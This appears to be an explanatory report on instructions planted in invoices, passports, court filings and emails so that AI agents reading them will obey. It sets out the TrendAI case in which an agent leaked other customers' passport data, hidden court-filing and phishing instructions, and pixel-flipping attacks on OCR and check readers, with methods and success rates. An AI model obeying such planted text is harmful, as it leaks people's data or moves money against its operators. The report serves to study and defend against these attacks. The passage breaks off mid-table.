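# Instructions planted in paper documents that AI systems read

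## What is a planted instruction, and how does an AI system come to read it?

A planted instruction is text that someone puts in a document so that an AI system reading it will treat it as a command. The document can be an invoice, a letter, a check or a passport. Businesses now give such papers to software built on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Some of this software uses agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a database or a payment system. If an agent is entering a supplier's bill in the accounts, and the bill contains an instruction to do something else as well, the agent may do both.

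In prompt injection, a language model follows an instruction contained in text that it received as data. The term dates from 2022, and the early cases mostly involved people typing at a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the victim's system but leaves text in a web page, email or file that the system later fetches in ordinary use. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications, and they named images as a possible carrier. A planted instruction on paper is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the words must stay legible through printing, posting and scanning to reach a model.

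### From the envelope to the payment

Suppose a supplier prints an invoice and posts it to a customer whose accounts department runs an AI agent. A scanner or phone camera first turns the paper into an image, a step called capture. The image records the pattern of ink on one side of the sheet, but not the feel of the paper, the dents left by a pen, or the envelope and its postmark.

Capture also deprives the attacker of the hidden text that many attacks on document readers place inside a digital file, where people do not see it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that PDF parsers passed such text on as ordinary text, while character recognition run on an image ignored it. A printed sheet has no hidden layer, so an attacker who works on paper must leave marks that a camera or scanner can pick up. After capture, the office holds an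 image file and treats it as a true copy of what the supplier sent.

Next, the system cleans up the image. It straightens the page, removes specks and often binarizes the image, making every pixel either black or white. Some systems skip this stage. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a study of the identity paperwork that banks collect under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, treats clean-up as a separate stage and compares the pipeline with and without it. Binarization removes shades of grey. If 0 is black, 255 is white and the cutoff is 200, a pale line of value 190 becomes as black as the invoice total, and a line of value 210 disappears. A faint remark can therefore leave this stage looking as official as everything else. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, not from an experiment on attack texts.

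In the older and still common design, optical character recognition (OCR) software then turns the image into text. Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues (2025) note in *Invoice Information Extraction* that this step often loses layout, font styles, logos and table structure. Any misread character also carries over into the later stages. The loss matters for security as well as accuracy. A clerk who sees an odd sentence in small type below the footer has a reason to question it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a model processing a digital file receives flattened text, while the evidence for distrusting a passage stays in the layout or rendering of the original. The same should be true of scans.

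The language model now receives a prompt, which is all the text it will work from. According to Yashwant and colleagues, a typical prompt for invoice extraction contains a role, the task instructions, the desired output format, perhaps a few worked examples, and the OCR text of the invoice. The customer wrote everything except the invoice text, which a stranger wrote. The model's answer is usually a set of named fields, such as supplier, date, amount and account number. Once these fields are stored in a database, they don't show which words on the page produced them.

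The next step depends on the product. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, for example by searching a supplier list or creating a record. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes one such system. The agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices (a paper invoice would have to be scanned first), sends each one to an OCR service, looks for a matching supplier, and drafts a purchase invoice. It operates the accounting program much as a human user would, choosing each step based on its instructions, the labels on the screen and the data on the page. If no supplier matches, a supervisor can tell the agent to create a supplier record from the OCR text, and the new record stays blocked until a person releases it.

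Microsoft's Payables Agent stops after drafting an invoice. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent never posts an invoice without human approval. It also states that testing included malicious invoice content, but gives no results. According to the preview documentation, Microsoft intends to make some steps in the process optional in time.

Other vendors' agents also handle payment. Payouts.com sells agents that read invoices, match them against purchase orders, execute payouts, and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*). In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a first live pilot in which agents initiate and complete payments through suppliers' own portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*).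 That pilot covers invoices the buyer has already approved, so its safety depends on the quality of the approval. By the time money moves, the payment system has an amount and a destination and no longer uses the sheet of paper.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and commands

Older computer systems had this problem too, and engineers fixed much of it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how people could once control the telephone network by whistling into the handset, because the switch took its commands on the same line that carried voices. Engineers solved this by moving commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field. A parameterised query sends the command and the user's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command.

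No equivalent exists for language models. The clearest account of why comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where the author is a technical director. Inside the model there is only a run of tokens (words or word fragments) and a prediction of the next one. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, the response is

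$$y = M(S, Q, D \oplus A)$$

where $S$ is the operator's standing instructions, $Q$ the user's request, $D$ the document and $A$ the words that an attacker has inserted into it. The attacker controls only $A$. But $M$ computes its answer from everything at once. Developers can mark where the document starts and ends, and they can train a model to rank the operator's instructions above the document's. Both measures shift the odds without creating a rule that the machine enforces. Greshake and colleagues drew the comparison that security engineers find most alarming: letting such a model process untrusted text resembles running untrusted code.

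A model's tendency to follow instructions, including planted ones, comes from training. A base model, trained only to predict text, is often poor at following instructions, so developers make it useful as an assistant by tuning it on pairs of instructions and responses. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after that tuning. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. For one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, the rate for attacks delivered as text rose from 2.4% before tuning to 69.0% after it.

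Models differ in how often they obey planted instructions. Across seven stock attack templates in a document-reading test, Zhang and colleagues recorded success rates of 0% against GPT-5.5, 5.4% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% against Grok 4.3. Attacks can succeed more often against the two more resistant models when attackers adapt. On a set of simulated banking tasks, a pool of attacks from automated search and human experts succeeded in 19.0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 14.3% against Opus 4.7. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can steer into misusing its authority, and planning for the risk that remains. The severity of that risk depends on the privilege gap, which is the difference between what the person submitting a document is allowed to do and what the agent reading it is allowed to do.

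### OCR text or the page itself

The newer design drops the separate OCR stage. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it can work from the scan directly.

The two designs are closer in accuracy than their advocates suggest, and much depends on the OCR. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, write that the vast majority of mature industry systems still use two stages. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on real business documents at the software company SAP, scoring them by F1, which combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of true fields that the system found. The best image-only result was 76.8 out of 100 and the best OCR-only result was 74.1, both from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, found a far wider gap on 350 scanned invoices from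 an industry archive. The best model got 92.71% of fields right from the image, while the best model working from parsed text got 64.03%. The most likely explanation is the parser, because SAP used a strong in-house OCR engine that preserves layout with white space, while Berghaus and colleagues used a general open-source tool and suspected it was the bottleneck.

In a third comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic check images. OCR followed by GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.917, and GPT-4.1 on the image alone reached 0.909. OCR followed by hand-written search patterns reached only 0.395. That system cannot follow planted instructions because it has no language model, and its low score largely explains why companies accept models that can.

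The choice of design matters more for security. Zhang and colleagues gave six vision-language models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one inside an image. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the image one, although they almost always followed either kind when it came alone. Liu and colleagues kept the planted command the same and changed only its form. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, followed commands to add a marker to its answer or reformat it in 70.96% of cases when it received the document as text, 41.80% when it received an OCR transcript of the page, and 1.11% when it received the page image.

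The middle figure is the relevant one for a mailroom, because OCR converts an instruction planted on paper from an image, which these models are less likely to obey, into text, which they obey more readily. OCR errors give little protection. When Liu and colleagues corrected the errors within the command, obedience rose by only about three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

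A model that reads the page directly can still obey planted instructions. The same Qwen model obeyed a different command, to replace its answer with a fixed phrase, in 77.96% of page images. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out roughly half of the marker and formatting commands from images. Trying up to eight prepared wordings closed most of the gap between text and image for those two kinds of command on Qwen and Gemini, but not on GPT-5-nano. In a smaller test, Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the marker and formatting commands but carried out far fewer, so the gap does not come mainly from failing to read the commands. Training can also shrink the gap. After Zhang and colleagues tuned three models on harmless instructions presented as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 points more often.

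Both groups used pages rendered by software rather than sheets that had been printed and scanned. It is reasonable to infer that the ordering carries over to real paper, but not to expect the same percentages.

### Forgery, adversarial examples and planted instructions

People have put lies in paper documents for as long as they have used paper to move money, and most defences are designed to catch false claims. A forgery makes the same false claim to people and machines, such as that a company is owed money or that a signature belongs to the account holder, and a good one gets past both clerks and scanners.

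An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it while people do not. The claim on the page may still be true. *VisInject* (2026), a study of tiny pixel changes, shows how making a model misread a page differs from controlling what it does. In one example, the researchers digitally altered a scanned shipping bill, hoping to make a small model ask for the user's card number. The model instead mistook the bill for a payment receipt, garbled the company's name and invented bank details.

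An AI system can read every character of a planted instruction correctly and then follow the instruction. Better OCR therefore does not prevent this, and may help the attacker a little.

A document can contain a planted instruction without being false in any respect. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing the screening system to approve it; the applicant is real and the career history may be accurate. SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents* relays a case from the security firm Bowbridge in which a supplier's quote led an agent to recommend the supplier as the cheapest when it was the most expensive. That instruction was in the file's metadata, which would not survive printing, but the document was still a genuine quote. An invoice can come from a real supplier, for goods that arrived, at the agreed price and with the right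 account number, and still carry one sentence addressed to the software. An authenticity check would correctly pass it. An attacker can also put a planted instruction in a forged invoice.

### What the attacker controls, knows and can test

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The basic one for a mailed document assumes only that the attacker decides what marks appear on one document and gets it into the pile. The attacker does not control the operator's instructions, the user's request, the scanner settings or the agent's permissions. Zhang and colleagues make much the same assumptions for digital attacks, where the attacker fully controls one untrusted channel but has no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of its tools.

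An attacker who doesn't know which tools an AI system uses may still be able to plant an instruction that works. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from the security company TrendAI, describes a demonstration in which an instruction in a passport image worked without naming any tool. Vendors also publish many details about their systems. For example, anyone can read which OCR service Microsoft's agent uses and the order in which the agent performs its steps.

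Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the target any number of times and see each response. This is the assumption that fits paper worst, because someone posting invoices gets one try per sheet, waits days, and may learn only whether a payment arrived. Failed tries can also give the attacker away. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. It therefore makes sense for the attacker to rehearse elsewhere. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this for text placed in physical surroundings. The researchers inserted each candidate text into pictures of the scene at random positions and sizes, had their own model read it back, and used the results to choose which text to deploy. A fraudster with a printer, a scanner and a subscription to a commercial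 model could do the equivalent for an invoice. The attacker still wouldn't know the target's own prompt and settings without working at the target organisation or knowing someone who does.

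## Has anyone attacked an AI system through a document?

People have attacked AI systems through documents several times, both in experiments and in earnest. The documents were digital files. Some of the planted instructions were in the image of the page, which a printer reproduces. Others were in a part of the file that a reader doesn't see, so they would be lost in printing.

### Text in the picture

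TrendAI showed in 2026 that text in a passport image could make an AI agent hand over other customers' data. Sean Park, one of its researchers, presented the work in March at a San Francisco security conference. The researchers built a replica of a bank's process for checking a new customer's passport under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They used ordinary commercial and open-source components, which Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026), a summary of the event, calls a "real-world stack". No bank took part, and TrendAI's full report calls the work a proof of concept.

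In the replica, a customer uploads an image of a passport through a web page. An OCR layer extracts the text and saves it in a database. An agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, then reads the saved text and picks out fields such as the name, date of birth, document number, expiry date and issuing authority. It writes these into a table of customer passports. Finally, a web page shows the customer the stored fields to confirm, as compliance rules require. The language model receives only the OCR text, not the image.

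The agent reached the database through an MCP server, a connector that lets a language model use a program as a tool. The agent needed to add a row for each new customer. Its permissions let it read and change every row in the database, and no other software checked what it wrote.

The researchers put a short text into the passport image, worded as an internal processing note. In it, they claimed that the customer's record was incomplete, which gave the agent a reason to look up other people's passports. The OCR layer copied the note along with the holder's name and date of birth, and the agent treated it as part of its task. The agent read other customers' recent passport records and wrote their details into the "issuing authority" field of the attacker's own record. The confirmation page then showed the attacker that record, including the stolen details.

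Trend Micro points out that limiting the agent to a fixed list of fields (a strict schema) did not stop the attack, because the stolen data went into one of those fields. Conventional security tools would have found little to flag, because the upload contained no malicious code and the agent used its own account on tables it had permission to use. TrendAI says the root cause was the privilege gap between the customer and the agent. The customer could upload one document and view one record, while the agent could read everyone's records, so the obvious remedy is to give the agent less access.

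The confirmation page delivered the stolen data to the attacker and showed at once whether an attempt had succeeded. Someone who mails a paper invoice has no such page, so to profit they would need the agent to send something out or change something that leads to a payment. TrendAI argues that the same technique would work with energy bills, payslips, tax returns and dispute forms. This is plausible because nothing in the attack depended on the document being a passport, but the researchers did not test those documents.

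TrendAI describes the text in the image as hidden, but it reached the model through OCR, so it must have been legible in the pixels. TrendAI does not report testing whether a bank employee looking at the same image would have noticed it.

A text that works once can fail on the next run or after the next model update, so the researchers automated the search for others. A main agent started several sub-agents and had them write attack texts that differed in meaning as well as wording. The requests were deliberately vague, because an explicit request might have triggered the models' safety training. The researchers tried the resulting 200 texts on 13 models from major vendors, for a total of 2,600 runs.

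TrendAI published the outcomes as a chart of full and partial leaks, and wrote that it shows "breadth, not a ranking". The main finding was that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked data, fully or partly, in response to at least one text. A vendor would count even if one model leaked only partly, in one of its 200 runs (0.5%). The total number of runs works out to one per pairing of text and model, so some texts that failed might have worked on a second try. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness extends well beyond one company's models, but poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed, and TrendAI states no overall success rate. It also does not specify whether all 200 texts passed through an image and OCR or went to the models directly as text.

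Two other demonstrations in the same report used text-only support tickets. One ticket led an agent to copy login tokens from a company's database into a comment thread that the attacker could read. The other led an agent to encrypt every customer's email address. The researchers needed seven versions of the second ticket before it worked reliably, and they tested each version on the live agent, which an attacker working by post could rarely do.

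### Text in the file

An experiment with an algebra quiz shows how text that never appears on the screen can reach a model. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two versions of the quiz that looked the same when displayed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version had additions in its text layer, the machine-readable text that a PDF carries alongside the drawn page. One was a sixth problem, a routine quadratic equation. Others asked an AI solver to identify itself, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

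Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the problems on the page of the clean quiz. With the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem, but neither produced the signature or the film phrase, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted that the extra problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the problem.

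The experiment consists of four answer sheets, one for each assistant and version, and Howard did not control how either product processed the PDF, so it can't establish a failure rate. But the results fit the passport case. The assistants refused requests that looked out of place in an algebra quiz and accepted one that looked like more algebra, and TrendAI's note read like a routine office instruction. If this pattern holds more widely, a planted instruction is most likely to succeed when it resembles the agent's current task, and it may then look harmless to a human reader too.

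The best-documented case outside the laboratory comes from a court. On July 24, 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* in the Connecticut Superior Court. The motion asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to respond. The clerk had already refused one. The motion also contained white text on a white background, in three-point type according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, that instructed any AI system reading the document to side with the plaintiff and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. According to the court's order, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the hidden text appeared under the heading and again at the end so that a model would read it more than once.

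Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. ordered the plaintiff to explain and warned against concealing text. The plaintiff then hid more white text in another filing, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing, the plaintiff submitted two more filings, one with a hidden greeting and one with a hidden link to a video. The plaintiff told the judge that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not find this credible. On August 6 he withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required paper filings instead.

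The hidden instructions did not influence the case. The judge explained that the court uses no AI tools to review filings (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*), but still punished the attempt. It is unclear whether an AI tool would have obeyed the instructions. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested similar hidden text, some models caught it and others did not.

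Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a US court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a similar case in Brazil in May. Two lawyers had used white text on a white background to tell the court's AI tools to review their petition without challenging it. The court fined them 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline. Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had already asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court software might sometimes take in one document while the judge reads another.

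Criminals have used the same gap in email, at first mainly to get past security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message from September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Hidden text in the message told any language model examining it to classify it as harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks of this kind made up almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real use.

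By October some attackers were also targeting assistants that read mail for office staff. Mascellino (2026) relays examples from the security company Barracuda in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. In one, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the AI summarising it to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. In another, a job applicant's CV contained an instruction for a screening tool to award full marks. Barracuda gave no figure for how common such messages are.

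A campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026 went further and asked the agent to act. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's October 26 report on the campaign, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays the details. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive or a co-founder. They carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, a kind of supplier that businesses really use. An invented email thread made the request look established, and the emails offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

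Besides the text meant for a human reader, the body of the email contained a hidden message for an AI agent. The attackers had formatted it to take up no space on the screen and written it in Unicode tag characters, which correspond one to one with ordinary letters but aren't displayed by mail programs. They instructed the agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the target company that looked like an accounts-payable mailbox. The agent didn't have to pay anyone, only move a false invoice to a place where staff or software would expect to find real ones.

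Trent reports no case in which an agent obeyed. When Sublime Security tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting the email. These tests don't establish whether a working mail agent with permission to forward messages would have forwarded the invoice.

Invisible characters alone do not prove that someone is targeting an AI system. Microsoft (2026) searched for Unicode tag characters to find hidden AI instructions in email. An early version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. The refined version found a wave of finance-themed phishing in February 2026, but the senders were using the characters to evade filters and included no instructions for an AI. Counting emails with hidden characters would therefore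 overstate the number of prompt injections.

### What is left after printing

Sorted by channel, the cases fall almost entirely on one side.

| Case | Where the instruction sat | Channel | If someone prints the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport demonstration, 2026 | In the picture of the passport | Image | It stays, if the print is legible |
| Algebra quiz, November 2026 | In the PDF's text layer | File layer | It vanishes |
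| Connecticut court filing, July 2026 | In white three-point type | File layer | It vanishes but may leave a gap |
| Brazilian court petition, 2026 | In white type | File layer | It vanishes but may leave a gap |
| False Booking.com invoice, September 2025 | In a hidden block of the email | File layer | It vanishes |
| Invoice emails, October 2026 | In invisible characters in the email | File layer | It vanishes |
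| None of these cases | In ink on a sheet that went through a scanner | Paper | |

The last column is based on how printing works, not on a test of each document. An office printer has no white ink and leaves white areas bare, so white letters on a white page give a scanner nothing to record. Unicode tag characters have no visible shape to print. A PDF's text layer stays in the file, as do the comments and zero-width characters that Barracuda found in emails. Barracuda also found instructions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters and digits. Base64 could survive printing if it were in the visible part of a message, but a clerk would see a block of gibberish.

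Bush and Gray write that both OCR and software that extracts text from a file can read white or tiny text. For white text, this is wrong whenever the OCR works from an image of the page, because the text has no contrast with the background. It can be true of products that are sold as OCR but read a PDF's existing text layer when there is one. Whether white text can reach an office's agent therefore depends on which method its software uses.

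Tiny black text, such as three-point type, does leave ink on the page. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so a line of three-point type is about one millimetre high. At 300 dots per inch, a common scanner setting, the line is about 12 pixels high and the letters are smaller still. OCR software may struggle to read letters that small, and a person may notice a thin grey line even if they can't read it.

White text can also be detected on paper, because the invisible words leave a gap on the page. According to Bush and Gray, Judge Spader was reviewing the docket on paper when he noticed unusual white space, which led him to the instructions hidden in the file.

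The judge's sanction also relied on the difference between the channels. He called paper filing "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". That should work against white text, but it would not stop the plaintiff from printing an instruction in ordinary black type. The judge did not object to that in principle, and wrote that the plaintiff had been free to address the court's possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer. A court can take that view because people read its filings. But in a mailroom where an agent reads the invoices first, a sentence in plain black type may reach the software before any person sees it.

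Of these cases, only the passport demonstration used a method that could carry over to paper, because its text was already part of the picture and a printer would reproduce it. The demonstration did not show whether the text would still be readable after printing and scanning, or whether an agent would still obey it. Researchers have misled vision models with printed signs, but those signs were placed in front of a camera rather than submitted as documents to an office's intake system.

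None of these accounts describes an attack, or even a test, in which an instruction printed on real paper reached an AI system through a scanner. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Sublime Security, Barracuda and Microsoft found their cases by examining email, and posted letters don't pass through email filters. If an agent did obey an instruction on a posted invoice, the first sign might be a wrong entry in the accounts, which staff could easily attribute to a misreading.

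## Can tiny changes to printed text make a machine misread it?

Tiny changes to a digital image of text can make a machine misread it, as researchers have shown repeatedly since 2018. There is much less evidence from real paper, mainly one word that two researchers printed and scanned, and a set of ovals from election ballots. The difference matters because someone who mails an invoice controls the ink on the page but not the pixels in the scan.

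### Photographs, road signs and many views

The first tests of adversarial examples outside the computer used photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed slightly altered pictures and photographed the prints with a phone. An image classifier still mislabelled many of the photographs. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign.

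An alteration calculated for one exact image tends to fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the alteration over many simulated views at once. In a common form of the method, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y'\big) \,\big]$$

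Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size. $T$ is a collection of random changes to the image, such as rotation, scaling or dimmer light, and $t$ is one of them. The model is $f$, the wrong answer that the attacker wants is $y'$, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $y'$. The attacker wants the alteration that brings the output closest to $y'$ on average over the changes in $T$. For a scanned page, $T$ would include a slight tilt, blur, the printer's dot pattern and the scanner's brightness.

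An alteration that has to work in many views usually needs to be larger than one that only has to work in a single file. People are used to stickers and graffiti on stop signs, so a larger alteration there may not seem suspicious, but stray marks stand out against the white background of a page of text.

### Turning words into their opposites

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program whose trained model anyone can download. Tesseract reads a whole line and outputs a string of characters, so a careless alteration mostly produces gibberish. They therefore chose 120 pairs of words that look similar but have opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend". For each word, they looked for the smallest change to its image that would make Tesseract read the opposite word. In most of the 16 font styles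 they tried, Tesseract read more than 90% of the altered words as their opposites. The lowest rate was 79%, for regular Courier.

They then altered whole pages from Hillary Clinton's published emails. Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and a request for 5 minutes as a request for 50. In another email, two changed words turned an increase in American forces into a decrease.

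All of this happened in image files. To make a version for paper, Song and Shmatikov optimised the alteration over different scales, following Athalye's approach, and pushed the model to high confidence in the wrong word. When they printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". The alteration was about five times as large as in a comparable digital example, and the printed word looked dirty.

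Most alterations of that size fail because Tesseract returns nothing when an image is too noisy. In tests on 500 images of words, the rejection rate rose with the size of the alteration. An attacker working on paper needs a change large enough to survive scanning but small enough for Tesseract to accept, and the researchers concluded that this requirement largely defeats existing methods. They give no success rate for printed words. Their one example shows that a printed word can be misread, but at a resolution well below what offices normally use.

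The attack also has to be tailored to each document and OCR program. Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it, so an altered word may no longer fool it when copied into another document. The altered images did not fool other OCR programs. One of these, OCRopus, first converts the page to pure black and white, which removed almost all of the alteration.

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, confined the noise to the shape of a watermark because people expect watermarks on documents and ignore them. Working with image files and full access to a Chinese OCR model, they made it produce the wrong text they had chosen for 60.8% of 158 sentences, compared with 92.4% when the noise could go anywhere. A variant that thickened the edges of the letters, like a printing defect, reached 87.3%. When they gave the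 basic watermark images to Tesseract, an OCR system they had not used to make them, 88.0% produced some error but only 19.0% produced the intended one. A follow-up method, *FAWA* (2020), reached 100% with smaller changes, again with full access to the model.

For fraud, it matters greatly whether an attacker can choose the error or only cause one. If the machine garbles an account number, the invoice probably goes to a person for correction, but if it reads a plausible wrong number, the payment may go to a thief.

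### The check reader

Many systems that read checks and invoices first convert the page to pure black and white, as OCRopus does. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) investigates whether that makes them safe.

Black-and-white images are harder to attack than greyscale ones. In a greyscale image, an attacker can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. In a black-and-white image, a small shift disappears when the system rounds the pixel back to black or white, and a shift large enough to survive the rounding flips the pixel and leaves a visible speck. The usual optimisation methods, which approach a solution in small steps, don't work either, so the attacker has to search an enormous number of combinations of flipped pixels. Balkanski and colleagues proved that some simple classifiers can withstand a large number of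 flips, so a small attack may not exist.

Their method, called SCAR, builds the alteration one pixel at a time. For each candidate pixel $p$ it calculates a gain,

$$g_p = F(x')_y - F(x' + e_p)_y$$

where $F(x')_y$ is the system's confidence in the correct reading $y$ of the current image $x'$, and $x' + e_p$ is the same image with pixel $p$ flipped. A large gain means that the flip makes the system much less sure of the right answer. SCAR keeps a flip with a large gain and repeats the process until the reading changes or the number of flips reaches a limit. The attacker needs to see the system's confidence scores but nothing of its inner workings.

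Flipped pixels in the middle of white paper look like dirt, so SCAR mainly flips pixels at the edges of strokes. A pixel qualifies if at least one of its eight neighbours is the opposite colour. Flipping these pixels slightly roughens the outline of a stroke, much as ordinary printing or handwriting does. The attack then needs slightly more flips, but they are far less noticeable. To reduce the number of queries, SCAR first tries the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and the pixels that had large gains in the previous round.

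Tiny changes can make a machine misread clean printed text. Balkanski and colleagues tested Tesseract on 100 images of four-letter English words. In about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word.

Checks are harder because they state the amount twice. The software reads the figures with one model and the words with another, and flags the check if the two readings disagree or if either model has low confidence. An attacker who turns 100 into 900 must also turn "one hundred" into "nine hundred". If $F_C$ is the model for the figures and $F_L$ the model for the words, the attacker needs a wrong amount $y_t$ and an altered image $x'$ that solve

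$$\max_{x',\, y_t \neq y} \; F_C(x')_{y_t} + F_L(x')_{y_t} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i F_C(x')_i = \arg\max_i F_L(x')_i = y_t$$

with a limit on the number of flipped pixels. The condition on the right is the cross-check: both models must prefer the same wrong amount.

Finding such an amount is difficult because both models are often almost certain of the true amount on an unaltered check, and the few alternatives they list may not overlap. The researchers first lowered both models' confidence in the true amount, without aiming for any particular error, so that other amounts appeared as alternatives. They compared these amounts by the lower of the two models' scores and chose the one that scored highest. They then attacked the figures and the words separately, with that amount as the target. The attacker therefore has limited control over what amount the models read on the altered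 check.

Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks and tested it on images of checks. They got it to misread 19 of 111 checks (17.1%). In one case, the software read a $401 check as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both the amount in figures and the amount in words. They report that about three-quarters of the successful attempts were misread with at least 50% confidence in both places. Their exact figure is 76.5%, which doesn't match any whole number of checks out of 19.

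In the high-confidence successes, the researchers flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. They also made an average of more than 10,000 queries per check, which a thief without a copy of the bank's software could hardly do unnoticed.

The cross-check seems to have helped a lot. The same method succeeded almost every time against a single network that read handwritten numbers from Uruguayan bank checks. The comparison is rough because that network was a different system, but Balkanski and colleagues also consider the cross-check a major reason commercial check readers are harder to fool. Banks also have other controls, such as positive pay, which compares a check with the issuer's list of checks written.

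The researchers did not print any of the altered checks. They proposed that an attacker could bypass paper by feeding the altered file to a banking app in place of the picture from the phone's camera. They describe this substitution as easy on Android.

The attack would probably be much less reliable on printed checks. On a check six inches wide, one pixel of an image 1,000 pixels wide covers about 0.15 millimetres. A new photograph would divide the check into pixels along different lines, so a flipped pixel might be split between two or more new ones. The attack changes pixels at the edges of the ink, which are especially unstable because they cover both ink and bare paper, and a small change in lighting can decide whether binarization makes them black or white. This is an inference from how cameras and binarization work, not an experimental result.

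### What printing did to altered ballots

In the most thorough test with a real printer and scanner, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues considered a dishonest or hacked printing company that prints ballots with ovals that look empty but that a vote-counting machine reads as filled. They attacked six classifiers they had trained themselves, not the software in any real voting machine. They printed the altered ovals on an office laser printer, scanned them at 200 dots per inch, and cleaned up the images before classifying them.

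The table shows the share of blank ovals that three of the classifiers still read correctly as the attackers raised the limit on how much they could change each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Classifier | Image | Change of 4 | Change of 8 | Change of 16 | Change of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple linear model) | Digital | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Printed and scanned | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% |
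| SimpleCNN (a small neural network) | Digital | 100% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
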